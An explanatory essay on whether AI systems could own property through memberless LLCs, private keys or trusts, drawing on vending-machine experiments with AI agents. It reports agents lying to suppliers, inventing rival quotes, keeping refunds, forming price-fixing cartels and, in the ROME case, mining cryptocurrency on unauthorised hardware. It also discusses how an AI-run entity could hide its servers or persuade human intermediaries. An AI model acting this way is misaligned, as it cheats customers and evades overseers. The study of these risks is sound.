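Suppose the storage company registers in a state that allows memberless LLCs and then buys a building in a state that does not. If someone challenges the purchase because the company has no members, a court in the second state will normally apply the first state's law and find that the company exists. The second state's law still covers the sale, the property tax and any injury to a visitor. The company would ordinarily have to register there as an out-of-state business, but Bayern notes that registering does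 not change its internal rules. If it doesn't register, the main penalty is that it can't sue in that state's courts until it does.

LoPucki objects that the word "internal" is misleading, because a company's home law also affects strangers. It determines who or what can run the company and how much the police can find out about it. Lawyers tend to assume that this law affects only the company's managers and investors, who chose to be involved.

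He doubts that the permissive places would tighten their rules, because they earn money from registrations and companies can go elsewhere. He sees the result as a race to "no meaningful regulation at all". Spotlight Delaware reported in June 2026 that taxes and fees on more than 2 million companies bring Delaware over $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. Its Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told a public meeting that the proposed AIC, a new kind of company, would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Delaware's governor had replied "On it!" to an April post by the billionaire Mark Cuban, which said that some state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin, a digital coin pegged to a currency such as the dollar.

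*Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) reports that several other states have already adapted their laws to firms that run on code. Vermont allows an LLC to govern itself "in whole or in part" through a blockchain, the kind of shared ledger that records cryptocurrency. Wyoming has a form of LLC for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), in which people pool digital assets for a common purpose. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a clinic that explored whether an AI system could be the managing member of such a company. This may be harder than Bayern's methods, since a member normally has to be a legal person.

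Competition between jurisdictions need not favour companies without humans, however. Delaware collects an average of roughly 1,000 dollars per company, so a thousand memberless LLCs would add about a million dollars, or 0.05% of what the state already collects. A scandal that drove ordinary companies away would cost far more. This gives a large registry a reason to be careful, and Delaware is proposing to test AI-run companies before it admits them generally. But a small jurisdiction with little reputation to lose might accept them for the revenue, and under the internal affairs rule, one such jurisdiction could be enough to let these companies operate elsewhere.

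Someone still has to file the papers to form a company. In July 2025 Patibanda-Sanchez said that an AI agent could perhaps raise money or buy companies but probably could not start an LLC in Delaware, because of the "human touches" in the process, according to Government Technology's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*. This is consistent with Bayern's methods, in which a human founder does the filing, but it makes it harder for an AI-run company to create more companies unaided. LoPucki would answer that the company could hire someone to do it. How well the human steps work as a safeguard would then depend on what that person asks before signing.

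### Control through a private key

A program can hold cryptocurrency without a company. A digital coin is data, which people can copy, so for years experts thought digital money would need a trusted institution to stop someone from spending the same coin twice. Bitcoin, whose inventor used the name Satoshi Nakamoto, solved the problem without one. Computers around the world keep a shared record of payments, and they must do a lot of otherwise useless computation to add to it. If two versions of the record conflict, the network accepts the one that took more computation to produce.

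Before the network accepts a payment, it checks that the payment has a valid signature from the right private key and that nobody has already spent the coins. A bank would also have to verify its customer's identity.

In 2014 Bayern described a program that stores backup files for customers, takes payment in bitcoin and uses the bitcoin to rent more storage. It could expand into the physical world by getting people to install and fill vending machines and paying them after checking their work. He thought the online version was already a minor engineering job. The program's owner, if anyone could identify one, would presumably hold legal title to its earnings.

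Bayern suggests that a court could still intervene by ordering officials to break into the computer that runs the program and seize the key. If that worked, he sees no reason to stop people from suing such a program directly. Victims could also sue the designer for negligence if they could find her. Forming an LLC would not protect her, because limited liability protects owners from the company's debts, not from claims over their own negligence. A selfish developer therefore has little reason to form a company. Bayern proposes giving developers more protection if they do form one, so that the program has an address and a legal identity. This would help people who wanted to sue the program, but it would also add to the worry that firms could use AI-run companies to escape liability, unless the law also required those companies to hold enough money to pay claims.

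A claimant would be worst off if an LLC with no human members had title to the coins and only the program had the key. The claimant could win a judgment against the LLC and still be unable to collect, because no human owner or manager could make the payment.

Large financial firms give AI systems control in a more conventional way. According to Spotlight Delaware, the chair of the Delaware committee that drafted the AIC proposal said in June 2026 that Morgan Stanley, an investment bank, was already granting AI agents access to stock-trading platforms. In ordinary trading of this kind, a person or company legally owns what is in the account, and the bank can shut off the agent's access. Trading software has long worked this way. Human ownership did not prevent the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading went wrong and the American stock market briefly lost almost a tenth of its value.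 The owners could switch their programs off, but the programs traded faster than people could react.

### Where the system still depends on people

An AI system that runs a memberless LLC or holds a private key still needs services from others, and someone could stop it through any one of those services.

An LLC can legally have a bank account, and LoPucki expects an algorithmic entity to hire people to open one. If the bank asks who controls the company, it would have to accept a false answer, or one that names no human, to open the account. A careful bank would refuse, but this safeguard depends on how thoroughly banks check, since a careless one might see a registered business with a human representative and ask nothing more.

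The program could avoid banks by using only cryptocurrency, as long as its suppliers accept it. But most landlords and electricity companies want dollars. To get dollars, the program would have to sell its coins, usually through an exchange, and an exchange that checks its customers' identity raises the same difficulty as a bank. The program could instead sell to private buyers, though large sales would be harder to arrange, or pay a human to use the exchange on its behalf, though the human might keep the proceeds.

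Hosting is probably the most serious dependence, because software always runs on somebody's hardware, and a hosting company that discovers what it is running can turn the machine off. Bayern notes that a program can hide its location fairly well, and one with money can pay for several servers in different countries. But if the only copy of the program's key is on a machine that gets turned off, the coins stay on the ledger and nobody can ever spend them. Backups reduce that risk, but each one is another copy that an engineer could find and use.

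Such a company may need to sue or to defend itself in court. If the company cannot sue, a landlord can refuse to return its deposit with little risk. If someone sues the company and nobody responds, the court can enter a default judgment, so the claimant wins without a trial. LLC statutes typically require a company to name an agent to accept legal papers, so the claimant knows where to send them. Bayern suggests that the founder could hire a lawyer in advance with power only to defend lawsuits. The lawyer would need to be paid and could resign.

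## How do AI systems behave when they are given money to manage?

Much of the published evidence on how AI agents handle money comes from having them run vending machines. A vending business is small and easy to simulate, but running it involves finding suppliers, setting prices, paying bills and dealing with customers who want refunds. Andon Labs, the company behind the San Francisco gift shop that the agent Luna runs, has put AI agents in charge of both real and simulated machines. People mostly took advantage of the agents in the real shops, while several newer agents in the simulations lied to suppliers, kept money they owed customers and fixed prices.

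### The real shops

In spring 2025, Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent's instructions were that it was "the owner of a vending machine", that its task was to generate profits, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with customers, who were Anthropic employees. Staff from Andon Labs filled the fridge for an hourly fee and, without the agent's knowledge, also acted as its wholesaler.

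Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted one too, and Claudius sold the cubes for less than it had paid. It gave out discount codes freely, said it would stop, and started again within days. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also claimed to be a person wearing a blue blazer, and when someone from Andon Labs pointed out that an employee Claudius had mentioned did not exist, it threatened to find another restocking service. None of this looks much like an attempt to gain wealth or power. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too eager to please.

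For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, opened shops in New York and London, and gave Claudius better tools, including one that always showed what it had paid for each item. In December, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported that loss-making weeks had largely stopped. One of the most useful changes was a rule requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

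A second AI agent, Seymour Cash, was less useful as Claudius's manager. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses, so Cash was a poor check on Claudius's spending.

The agents' legal mistakes in this phase came from ignorance. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which American law has banned since 1958. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to act as a security officer. That was below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. Both times, an employee explained the problem and the agents backed down. Employees also persuaded Claudius that they had elected someone called Mihir as chief executive, and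 Anthropic had to reinstate Cash. An agent this gullible could do a lot of damage with a large fortune, but mostly for the benefit of whoever had persuaded it.

These shops could do little harm. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports seven real machines and a little over $14,000 in sales. In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius had to ask a human before it bought anything. Wall Street Journal reporters later tried to trick a version of the agent in their newsroom. According to Futurism, it started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish.

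### The simulated machines

In a simulation, researchers can leave an agent alone for a long time and run the same business again with another model. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent emailed wholesalers, played by another AI model, and a formula calculated sales at the prices the agent set. Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages but ended early if the agent failed to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's net worth at the end, counting unsold stock at cost.

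The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs. The one human who tried the task worked on it for five hours and finished with $844. But the model's worst run ended with $476, less than it had started with. In its shortest run, the model misread a delivery date, decided to close the business, and tried to contact the FBI when the $2 fee kept leaving its account. Backlund and Petersson justify the test on safety as well as commercial grounds, because many imagined dangerous scenarios require an AI system to acquire capital.

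Its successor, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a full simulated year and again starts the agent with $500. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the benchmark adds suppliers who try to cheat the agent and customers who demand refunds, and its main score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,017, according to Inc., and in July Claude Opus 5 reached $11,182, according to TechFeed.

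Newer models have not always done better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, released between those two models, sent fraudulent wholesalers roughly thirty times as much money as its predecessor had, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run.

Turning $500 into $11,182 in a year multiplies the money more than twentyfold, but this is very weak evidence of how fast a large AI fortune would grow. A vending machine can sell only a limited number of drinks, so investing another $11,000 in it would not earn the same rate of return.

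A bigger simulated business is harder to run. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each of five recent models 40,000 yuan and 20 machines supplied from one warehouse, with customer demand based on a real company's sales records. After 180 simulated days, four of the five had done worse than a simple program that reordered stock by fixed rules. Dividing each model's returns by what it cost to run also changed the ranking of the models. These results are some evidence against the view that AI owners will soon outcompete people, though a company could let its AI agent use the simple program.

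### Suppliers, refunds and cartels

Opus 4.6 attracted attention for its misconduct in Vending-Bench 2. According to Claude World, the agent told a supplier that it was a loyal customer ordering more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", while also buying from competitors. The supplier cut its prices by 40%. The agent also made up quotes from rival suppliers, and later models have done the same. Human buyers bluff about rival offers too, and a supplier can always refuse to lower its price.

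Opus 4.6 offered $3.50 back to a customer who was owed a refund, then decided to keep the money. In its review of the year, it listed "refund avoidance" among the strategies that had worked. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid out $8.54 in refunds over six runs of a competitive version of the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, with about $7,400 against $7,000 for Opus 5. Sol's refunds came to about $109 a run, or 1.5% of its final balance, so paying similar refunds would have cost Opus 5 very little. TechFeed points out that Anthropic had just described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models.

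In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version, the agents run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals into a cartel, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later. Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also set itself up as a wholesaler.

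Some of the betrayals between agents would have helped customers. Reece (2026) quotes an account of the July contest in which all the agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol then charged $2.14, giving up one cent of its 65-cent margin on each bottle to win its rivals' customers. Sol broke its word, but cartels are illegal because they hurt buyers, and cheating like this is one of the main reasons they break up. Opus 5 broke eleven truces over the six runs, and counting those as harm to people in the same way as an unpaid refund would be a mistake.

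Models differ a good deal in how they behave when managing money. Andon Labs found no deceptive or power-seeking behaviour in Opus 4.8 apart from price-fixing. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls the next model, Fable 5, a partial step back. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap at least this wide would appear in about one comparison in ten even if the two models were equally prone to collude.

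In five Arena runs against those two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to fix prices. It had already beaten Claude Opus 4.7 in April. Blockchain News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* cites OpenAI's chief executive, who is not a neutral source, for the claim that it won with "clean tactics". These results suggest that an agent can win the contest without joining a cartel.

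### How much did the instructions matter?

In Vending-Bench 2, the agent's instructions are to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance after one year. This wording encourages aggressive play, though it does not call for lies or cartels. Claudius, which was instructed only to make a profit, mostly gave money away. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the instructions, because Claudius was also an older model and dealt with real people.

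One defence of the newer models is that they were playing a game. Bluffing at poker is not lying, and an honest AI system might reasonably bluff in a business simulation if it could tell simulations from reality. The models' written reasoning gives this defence some support. Opus 4.8 wrote that the simulation allowed competitors to coordinate prices, and Fable 5 considered skipping a payment to customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". But Fable 5 had also written that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and it later considered, in the same run, a price-fixing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

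The defence that the models were only playing a game would be more reassuring if people could be sure that a model always knew whether it was in a simulation. A model that mistook a real shop for a simulation would cheat real customers. The wording of the instructions is also probably not the only cause, since GPT-5.5 did the same task without fixing prices. Researchers could learn more by repeating the test with an instruction to make a profit within the law, then checking how much less often the models lied and formed cartels.

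LoPucki expects legal threats to deter an algorithm less than a human criminal. In the simulation, however, where agents can report one another, Opus 4.8's reasoning addressed whether collusion was something it would "get reported for". Another time, it turned down a cartel as "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs contrasts this with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused on the ground that ethics mattered more than short-term gains.

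Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs suggests that Fable 5's limits may depend on how easily someone could detect the behaviour, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation. The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best, because what a model writes before it acts may not determine what it does. If the explanation is right, penalties could restrain AI systems reasonably well where courts and regulators can see what they are doing, and poorly elsewhere, which is much the same problem that companies with many human employees have.

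### Resources that nobody asked for

*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on Alibaba's ROME agent, reports that the agent used computers meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency, although no task called for it. This is closer to what people fear from misaligned systems than anything in the vending tests, because nobody had told the agent to make money. The report describes the behaviour as a side effect of training by reward. Mining did not help with the tasks, and it is hard to tell whether the agent had any goal in doing it, let alone planned to spend the proceeds.

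The ROME case weakens the idea that a ban on AI ownership would keep AI systems from acquiring assets. ROME mined cryptocurrency even though it had no legal right to use the computers this way and would not have legally owned any coins. Anthropic warned in its first Project Vend report that more capable AI systems may have reasons of their own to acquire resources without human oversight. Project Vend, in which an AI system ran an office fridge at a loss, provides little evidence for that prediction.

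### An experiment on money and an AI system's own ends

In all of the vending tests, the operators chose the goal, and any real money belonged to people. The agents' misconduct therefore resembles that of an overzealous employee. If an agent withholds refunds to raise a company's profits, the company could correct it, and a court could hold the company responsible. Such misconduct is a real danger, and it fits the worry that firms will use AI systems to do what they would rather not do themselves. But the tests are much weaker evidence of what an AI system would do with its own money.

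A more direct test would compare agents running on the same model under three conditions. The experimenters would tell one group that the money belonged to a company and that their job was to earn a profit. They would tell a second group that the money was theirs to save, spend, give away or return, and would give them no goal. A third group would have the same freedom but no money, so the experimenters could see what difference the money made.

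Each agent would need several weeks and the chance to buy the things that worry people most, such as more computing power for itself, human labour or political advertising. A human would need to be able to block dangerous payments. Partway through, the experimenters would ask for the money back and see whether the agent returned it, argued or tried to hide it.

The agents' choices might still be hard to interpret. A model that gave everything to charity might only be doing what its training had rewarded. The experimenters could therefore add a model trained to pursue an odd but harmless goal, such as getting one poem printed as often as possible. Since they would know the goal, they could measure how much further the model got with $1,000 than with nothing, and whether it broke more rules. This would test the claim that an AI system with property can do more harm than the same system without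 it.

The experiment would need many more runs than the vending tests. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 10% misconduct rate from a 20% rate takes about 200 runs in each group, while Vending-Bench 2 uses five per model. It would also be expensive, since a single run uses 60 to 100 million tokens, according to TechFeed (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word).

AI agents also cannot own money under present law, so telling one that the money was its own would be a lie. An agent that detected the lie might treat the exercise as another game. The experimenters could avoid lying by putting the money in a trust whose trustee had promised to carry out the agent's lawful choices.

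## What do trusts and guardianships show about property without a human owner?

Courts have long supervised property that its owner or beneficiary could not manage, including money for infants, dogs, temples and descendants not yet born. A trust that carried out an AI agent's choices would be new, however. Most of the rules courts have developed apply to the property's manager, and an AI system could be both the manager and the beneficiary.

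### How a trust divides ownership

When an aunt leaves 50,000 dollars with a bank for her nephew's schooling and writes the terms, she is the settlor of a trust. The bank has title to the money. The nephew has equitable title, a right to the benefit, and he can go to court if the bank spends the money on anything else. Crawford's *Less Trust Means More Trusts* calls the trust a "near-magical device" for splitting ownership like this.

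A trustee such as a bank could easily take the money it holds, so the law puts heavy duties on trustees. Brown, in *AI and trusteeship*, reviews the English duties and the cases behind them. A trustee must take as much care as an ordinary prudent person would in their own business, and courts expect more of a professional. It must keep accounts and show them to beneficiaries who ask, a duty that the settlor cannot remove. When it sells something, it must normally get the best price, though it can turn down a higher bidder who might not be able to pay. It can hire agents for some tasks but remains answerable for its own decisions.

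A trustee's strictest duty is loyalty. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the landlord refused to renew it for the child, the trustee took the new lease for himself. The court made him hand over the profits, even though the child could not have had the new lease. The judge admitted that this seemed hard on the trustee but would not relax the rule.

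Trustees also have to be fair between beneficiaries. In a 1987 case, a trust held 999 of the 1,000 shares in a company that owned a luxury hotel in Torquay, worth about £3 million. One man was due 46/80 of the shares, and five other people were due the rest. He asked for his shares, but they would have given him control of the company, and a controlling stake is worth more per share than a minority one. The others would have lost out, so the court ordered the trustees to sell the trust's shares on the open market.

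A court can replace a trustee who breaks these duties and make it repay the loss from its own money, but only if someone notices the breach and sues. Crawford (2026), in *Fiduciary Governance Without Beneficiaries*, describes the spread of "silent" trusts, which limit what beneficiaries know, and of proxies who stand in for beneficiaries. Both reduce court oversight.

### Trusts for dogs and public causes

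A purpose trust has no beneficiary. English judges have mostly refused to uphold such trusts since 1804, with a large exception for charities, because nobody could make the trustee carry them out. Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, argues that the beneficiary requirement was always meant to ensure that someone could enforce the trust, not to express a general theory of human flourishing. If she is right, whether the thing that benefits is human matters less than whether somebody else can take the trustee to court.

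Gifts for pets show how the law got around the problem. According to Beyer's *Pet Animals* (2000), some American courts held these gifts invalid, some tolerated them without enforcing them, and some enforced them. Where a court merely tolerated the gift, the trustee could spend the money on the animal but did not have to. Rounds, in *Trusts for pets*, describes an older way to make the animal's care enforceable, in which the settlor names a human beneficiary who receives an annuity for as long as he looks after the animal properly.

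The Uniform Trust Code, a model American statute from 2000 that the Maine Legislature printed with its official comments, takes a more direct approach. Under section 408, a trust for an animal is valid until the animal dies. The settlor can name a person to enforce it, and if she doesn't, a court can. Anyone with an interest in the animal's welfare can ask the court to appoint an enforcer or remove one. The court can also release money that the animal does not need. (New York has a similar power in its own law. When the hotel owner Leona Helmsley left 12 million dollars in trust for her dog, a judge cut it to 2 million.)

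Section 409 extends much of this to other lawful but noncharitable purposes, such as looking after a collection of vintage cars. States differ on how long such a trust can last. The Minnesota Legislature's *Noncharitable Trust Without Ascertainable Beneficiary* ends enforcement after 21 years. The Illinois General Assembly sets the same limit, after which the trust ends and any remaining property goes to the people named in the trust document or, if there are none, to the settlor or the settlor's heirs. The Arizona Legislature's *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary* allows 90 years, and the Maine Legislature's *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary* omits the sentence that sets a limit.

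An enforcer is a weaker check on a trustee than a beneficiary is. A nephew whose school fees come from a trust has a personal reason to object if the trustee doesn't pay them, whereas the enforcer of a vintage car trust loses nothing if the trustee neglects the cars. The settlor may also have chosen a friend of the trustee as enforcer. A court can appoint someone better, but someone has to tell it about the problem first.

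A public official, usually the attorney general, enforces charitable trusts. These trusts must serve purposes such as education, religion, health or the relief of poverty, and they can generally last forever. If the purpose fails, a court can use the doctrine of *cy-près* to redirect the money to something close to what the donor wanted.

Money can sit in a trust for a very long time before it is used. Hull & Hull's *A Trust in Limbo* (2024) describes Britain's National Fund, which an anonymous banker started in 1928 with half a million pounds to repay the national debt. The fund was never nearly large enough to do so, and it sat untouched for almost a century. By 2023 it held roughly £600 million, which is growth of a little under 8% a year, ignoring later donations. That year the Court of Appeal confirmed that the money should go towards reducing the debt. Hull & Hull take the decision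 to mean that a court should stay close to the spirit of a gift and not ask whether the gift was wise.

The National Fund shows that an ownerless fund can compound for generations while its managers spend almost nothing. It did no harm with its money, but it did little good, and the British public couldn't use the money in the meantime.

### The Thellusson will

Two centuries ago, a fortune that nobody could spend alarmed Parliament enough to change the law. The Scottish Law Commission's *Discussion Paper on Accumulation of Income and Lifetime of Private Trusts* (2010) gives a full account. The fortune belonged to Peter Thellusson, a merchant banker from a Swiss banking family who moved to England in 1760. He bought sugar plantations in the Caribbean and paid a reported £140,000 for an estate in Yorkshire. When he died in 1797, he was worth about £800,000.

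Thellusson's will left his widow more than £2,000 a year, each daughter £12,000 and each son £7,600, on top of large sums that the sons had already received. The rest, around £600,000, went to trustees. They were to use the income to buy land until the last of his sons, and of the grandsons alive or in the womb at his death, had died. Any children of those grandsons would also have counted if they had been born or conceived before he died. After the last of these deaths, the trustees would divide the fortune into three, one part for the eldest male descendant of each son. If there were no such descendants, the money would go towards the national debt. Nobody alive when Thellusson died could receive any of the accumulated fund.

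People calculated how large the fund could grow and were alarmed. At 5% compound interest, £600,000 grows to about £18 million in 70 years (600,000 × 1.05⁷⁰). The court report of the time gave a lowest estimate of more than £19 million. For comparison, in 1790 the prime minister, William Pitt, had borrowed £500,000 from the Bank of England for the government.

Thellusson's family went to court nine months after his death. In 1799 Lord Chancellor Loughborough called the will unkind and illiberal but upheld it because it broke no existing rule. He then introduced a bill to stop anyone from copying it. Lord Hawkesbury told Parliament that too much property in one person's hands would endanger the state. The bill passed by 50 votes to 3 and became the Accumulations Act 1800. It allowed a settlor to accumulate income for only one of four periods: the settlor's own life, 21 years after the settlor's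 death, the childhood of people alive or in the womb at that death, or the childhood of those who would otherwise have been entitled to the income. The Act did not apply to Thellusson's will, which the House of Lords upheld in 1805.

Nine people's lives counted, those of three sons and six grandsons, and the last of them died in 1856. In 1859 the estate was worth "little more than half a million", no more than at the start. The family and its lawyers had fought over it for about 60 years, which led to more than 950 court orders and cost some £150,000. In 1831 Lord Brougham, himself a Lord Chancellor, joked that the Court of Chancery had found a very effective way to prevent an accumulation that people had once thought would overturn the constitution.

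Legal fees don't explain the whole failure. Even if all £150,000 had left the fund on the first day, the other £450,000 would have grown at 5% to about £8 million by 1856. The estate must have earned much less than 5%, or running it must have used up most of the income. Brougham's figures support this, since the estate brought in about £20,000 a year when Thellusson died and only about £22,000 more than thirty years later.

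The Thellusson fund's losses are somewhat reassuring for anyone worried about an AI fortune that compounds for decades, because they suggest that a projection that assumes no costs, no lawsuits and steady returns will usually be far too high. But the fund lost money partly because a large family wanted it and had legal standing to fight for it. The National Fund, like an AI owner, had no heirs, and it grew roughly in line with a simple compound-interest calculation.

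### Franklin's funds and the rule against perpetuities

In a codicil to his will, Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to accumulate for 200 years. The cities were to lend the money to young married tradesmen at 5% interest. He calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a century. Each city could then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another hundred years, after which he expected each fund to hold £4,061,000.

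Franklin's funds ended in the early 1990s with about $5 million in Boston and a little over $2 million in Philadelphia. His target would have been about $7 million at 1990 exchange rates, so Boston came fairly close. Some borrowers failed to repay, and suitable borrowers became scarce as apprenticeships died out. Boston's managers did better partly because they put much of the money into ordinary investments. Human managers had to depart from the plan for it to work, and a program that followed the codicil to the letter might not have done so.

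Franklin could plan so far ahead because his funds were charitable. Private trusts faced an old limit, the rule against perpetuities. If a settlor leaves land to the first of her descendants to become a doctor, that might happen in ten years or in three hundred, and nobody can sell the land freely until it does. The traditional rule voids such a gift unless it is certain from the start that any claim will be settled within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the gift took effect. Thellusson's will obeyed this rule because he tied the trust's duration to the lives of people already living.

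The rule relies on human mortality. In 1932 an Irish judge, in a case about money left for the care of four greyhounds, held that the lives used to measure the period must be human. The same would presumably apply to AI systems, and it should, because a period that lasted as long as a program kept running could continue indefinitely.

Much of the United States has dropped the limit anyway. South Dakota abolished the rule in 1983, and other states followed as they competed for trust business, helped by a federal tax change that made very long trusts attractive to rich families. Florida now allows private trusts to last 1,000 years. Newman (2005) already wrote of the rule's "demise" in *The Intention of the Settlor Under the Uniform Trust Code*. A settlor can generally choose which state's law governs the trust, so one permissive state may be enough, much as with companies. England kept a limit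 when it reformed its law in 2009, but set it at 125 years and dropped most restrictions on accumulating income. Older trusts can still break the traditional rule. According to Appleby's *Beware* (2024), a court in Jersey found that indefinite duration was a cause of invalidity in a scholarship fund set up by a 1970s will.

The Scottish Law Commission thought that Parliament's reasons of 1800 were out of date. People had feared that huge landed estates would bring political and economic power, and by 2010 that no longer seemed a serious prospect. The Commission worried more about "dead hand" control, in which a settlor restricts later generations who know their own circumstances better. It suggested replacing fixed time limits with a power for courts to alter a trust after a material change of circumstances. That is sensible if only family money is accumulating, but Lord Hawkesbury's argument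 about danger to the state would be worth taking seriously again if AI systems could hold assets and reinvest them indefinitely.

### Gods and rivers as owners

In a trust, the trustee holds title to the property, but Indian law lets a Hindu deity own temple land and offerings in its own right. A human manager, called a *shebait*, looks after the property. Courts have long compared the position to that of a child's guardian, who can sell the child's land only out of need or for the child's benefit. If the manager steals from the temple or neglects it, worshippers can go to court. In 1925 the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for India, heard a family dispute over where an idol should be kept, and wanted the idol to have its own representative with no stake in the dispute.

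In Legal Futures' *Let robots own property, Supreme Court justice suggests*, Lord Hodge recalls that English law recognised the personality, under Indian law, of a ruined temple that was "little more than a pile of stones". The temple sued in London to recover a stolen bronze of the god Shiva, and won. However, when India's Supreme Court decided the dispute over the holy site at Ayodhya in 2019, it accepted the deity as a legal person but refused to treat the land itself as one.

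When New Zealand granted the Whanganui River legal personhood in 2017, it also transferred the Crown's parts of the riverbed to the river. Two human guardians act for the river. The Māori tribes with interests in the river nominate one, and the Crown nominates the other. Splitting the nominations helps prevent either side from using the river's property for itself.

These cases are flawed models for an AI owner because a deity or a river cannot contradict its guardian, hire a lawyer to remove him or offer him a share of the money, as an AI might. The safeguards all protect a helpless owner from its manager, whereas people who fear AI ownership mostly want protection from the owner.

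The guardianship of an adult is a closer comparison. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a "conservator" is someone a court appoints to manage the property of a child or an adult. A man with dementia may own a house and have strong views about selling it, but the conservator decides and answers to the court. Under a similar arrangement, an AI system could own ten million dollars and be unable to spend any of it without a human signature. The main danger would be that the system persuaded the conservator to do what it wanted. A court could reduce that danger by rotating conservators or by requiring two with different interests, as New Zealand does for the Whanganui River.

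### Could an AI system be the trustee?

Brown says that an AI system cannot be a trustee, at least in English law, because a trustee needs legal personality and an AI system has none. A trustee cannot delegate its discretion to an AI system either, because the Trustee Act 2000 assumes that agents are legal persons who can bear responsibility. Even investment advice from an AI system would not count as the "proper advice" that the Act requires, because the adviser needs a licence.

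Brown also argues, much less convincingly, that trusteeship takes a human touch that is beyond AI systems. His example of a decision too nuanced for them is the Torquay hotel, but the extra value of a controlling stake is textbook finance, and a good current model would very likely identify it. The legal argument does not need this claim about ability and will remain sound for longer without it.

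Others are more open to AI trustees. In Brown's account, Anselmo Reyes (not the Reyes who wrote on autonomous corporations) thinks an AI system could become an acceptable trustee, cheaper and more consistent than a human, with human "protectors" to assist it. Aleksei Gudkov describes AI systems as quasi-persons who could owe duties of loyalty to humans. Zhaoyi Li expects AI systems to take on such duties in company boardrooms, but only with a human in the loop. Brown answers that none of these proposals settles who is accountable when something goes wrong.

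A company can already be a trustee, and this may matter more than the debate over whether software can be one. If an LLC with no human members is valid, as Bayern argues, a program could run an LLC that acts as trustee. The LLC would be a legal person, so Brown's main objection would not apply. Licensing rules for trust companies would probably stop the LLC from selling its services to the public, but they might not cover a private family trust.

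An AI system can also make the decisions while a human remains trustee on paper. Stephen Murphy and David Hirsch of the law firm McGuireWoods wrote in 2025 about "settlor-trained" AI trustees, which would imitate the settlor after her death so that she could keep control of the trust. Family Wealth Report, a trade publication, warns that some AI systems already adjust portfolios too fast for a human to review, and that a trust document may excuse the trustee for failing to supervise. Under the Uniform Trust Code, no such clause can excuse bad faith or reckless indifference to the beneficiaries. In states that follow the Code, a trustee who signed whatever the system produced for years without looking would risk liability.

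*Should Trusts Be Legal Persons?* (Hofri-Winogradow, 2026) cautiously favours making trusts legal persons. At present, the assets have to be transferred to the new trustee whenever the old one leaves. If the trust itself held title, they would not have to move. That would make it easier to dismiss an AI manager, but it would also mean that no human or bank would need to hold title.

### Could it be a beneficiary, or the purpose of a trust?

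Under the Uniform Trust Code, a beneficiary must be a "person", and according to the comments, anyone who can hold title to property can be a beneficiary. An AI system cannot hold title, so a gift in trust "for Claude" would need to qualify as something else. A legislature could change this. Lord Hodge saw "no reason in principle" why the law could not create a separate personality for computers. But Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality* reports that a discussion paper from the Law Commission of England and Wales found it unclear whether any current system was advanced enough to warrant it. Chesterman's chapter *From Slaves to Synths?* concludes that neither the practical nor the moral grounds for personhood are strong enough yet.

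In England, a trust might not keep an AI system that became its beneficiary from taking control of the money. Since a case of 1841, an adult beneficiary entitled to the whole fund has been able to demand it at once, whatever the settlor wrote, so an AI system that was the only beneficiary might be able to turn its trust into outright ownership. American law is stricter. The Code lets beneficiaries end a trust early only if the settlor agrees or a court finds that the trust no longer serves a material purpose. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Requirements for creation*, the same person also cannot be both the only trustee and the only beneficiary.

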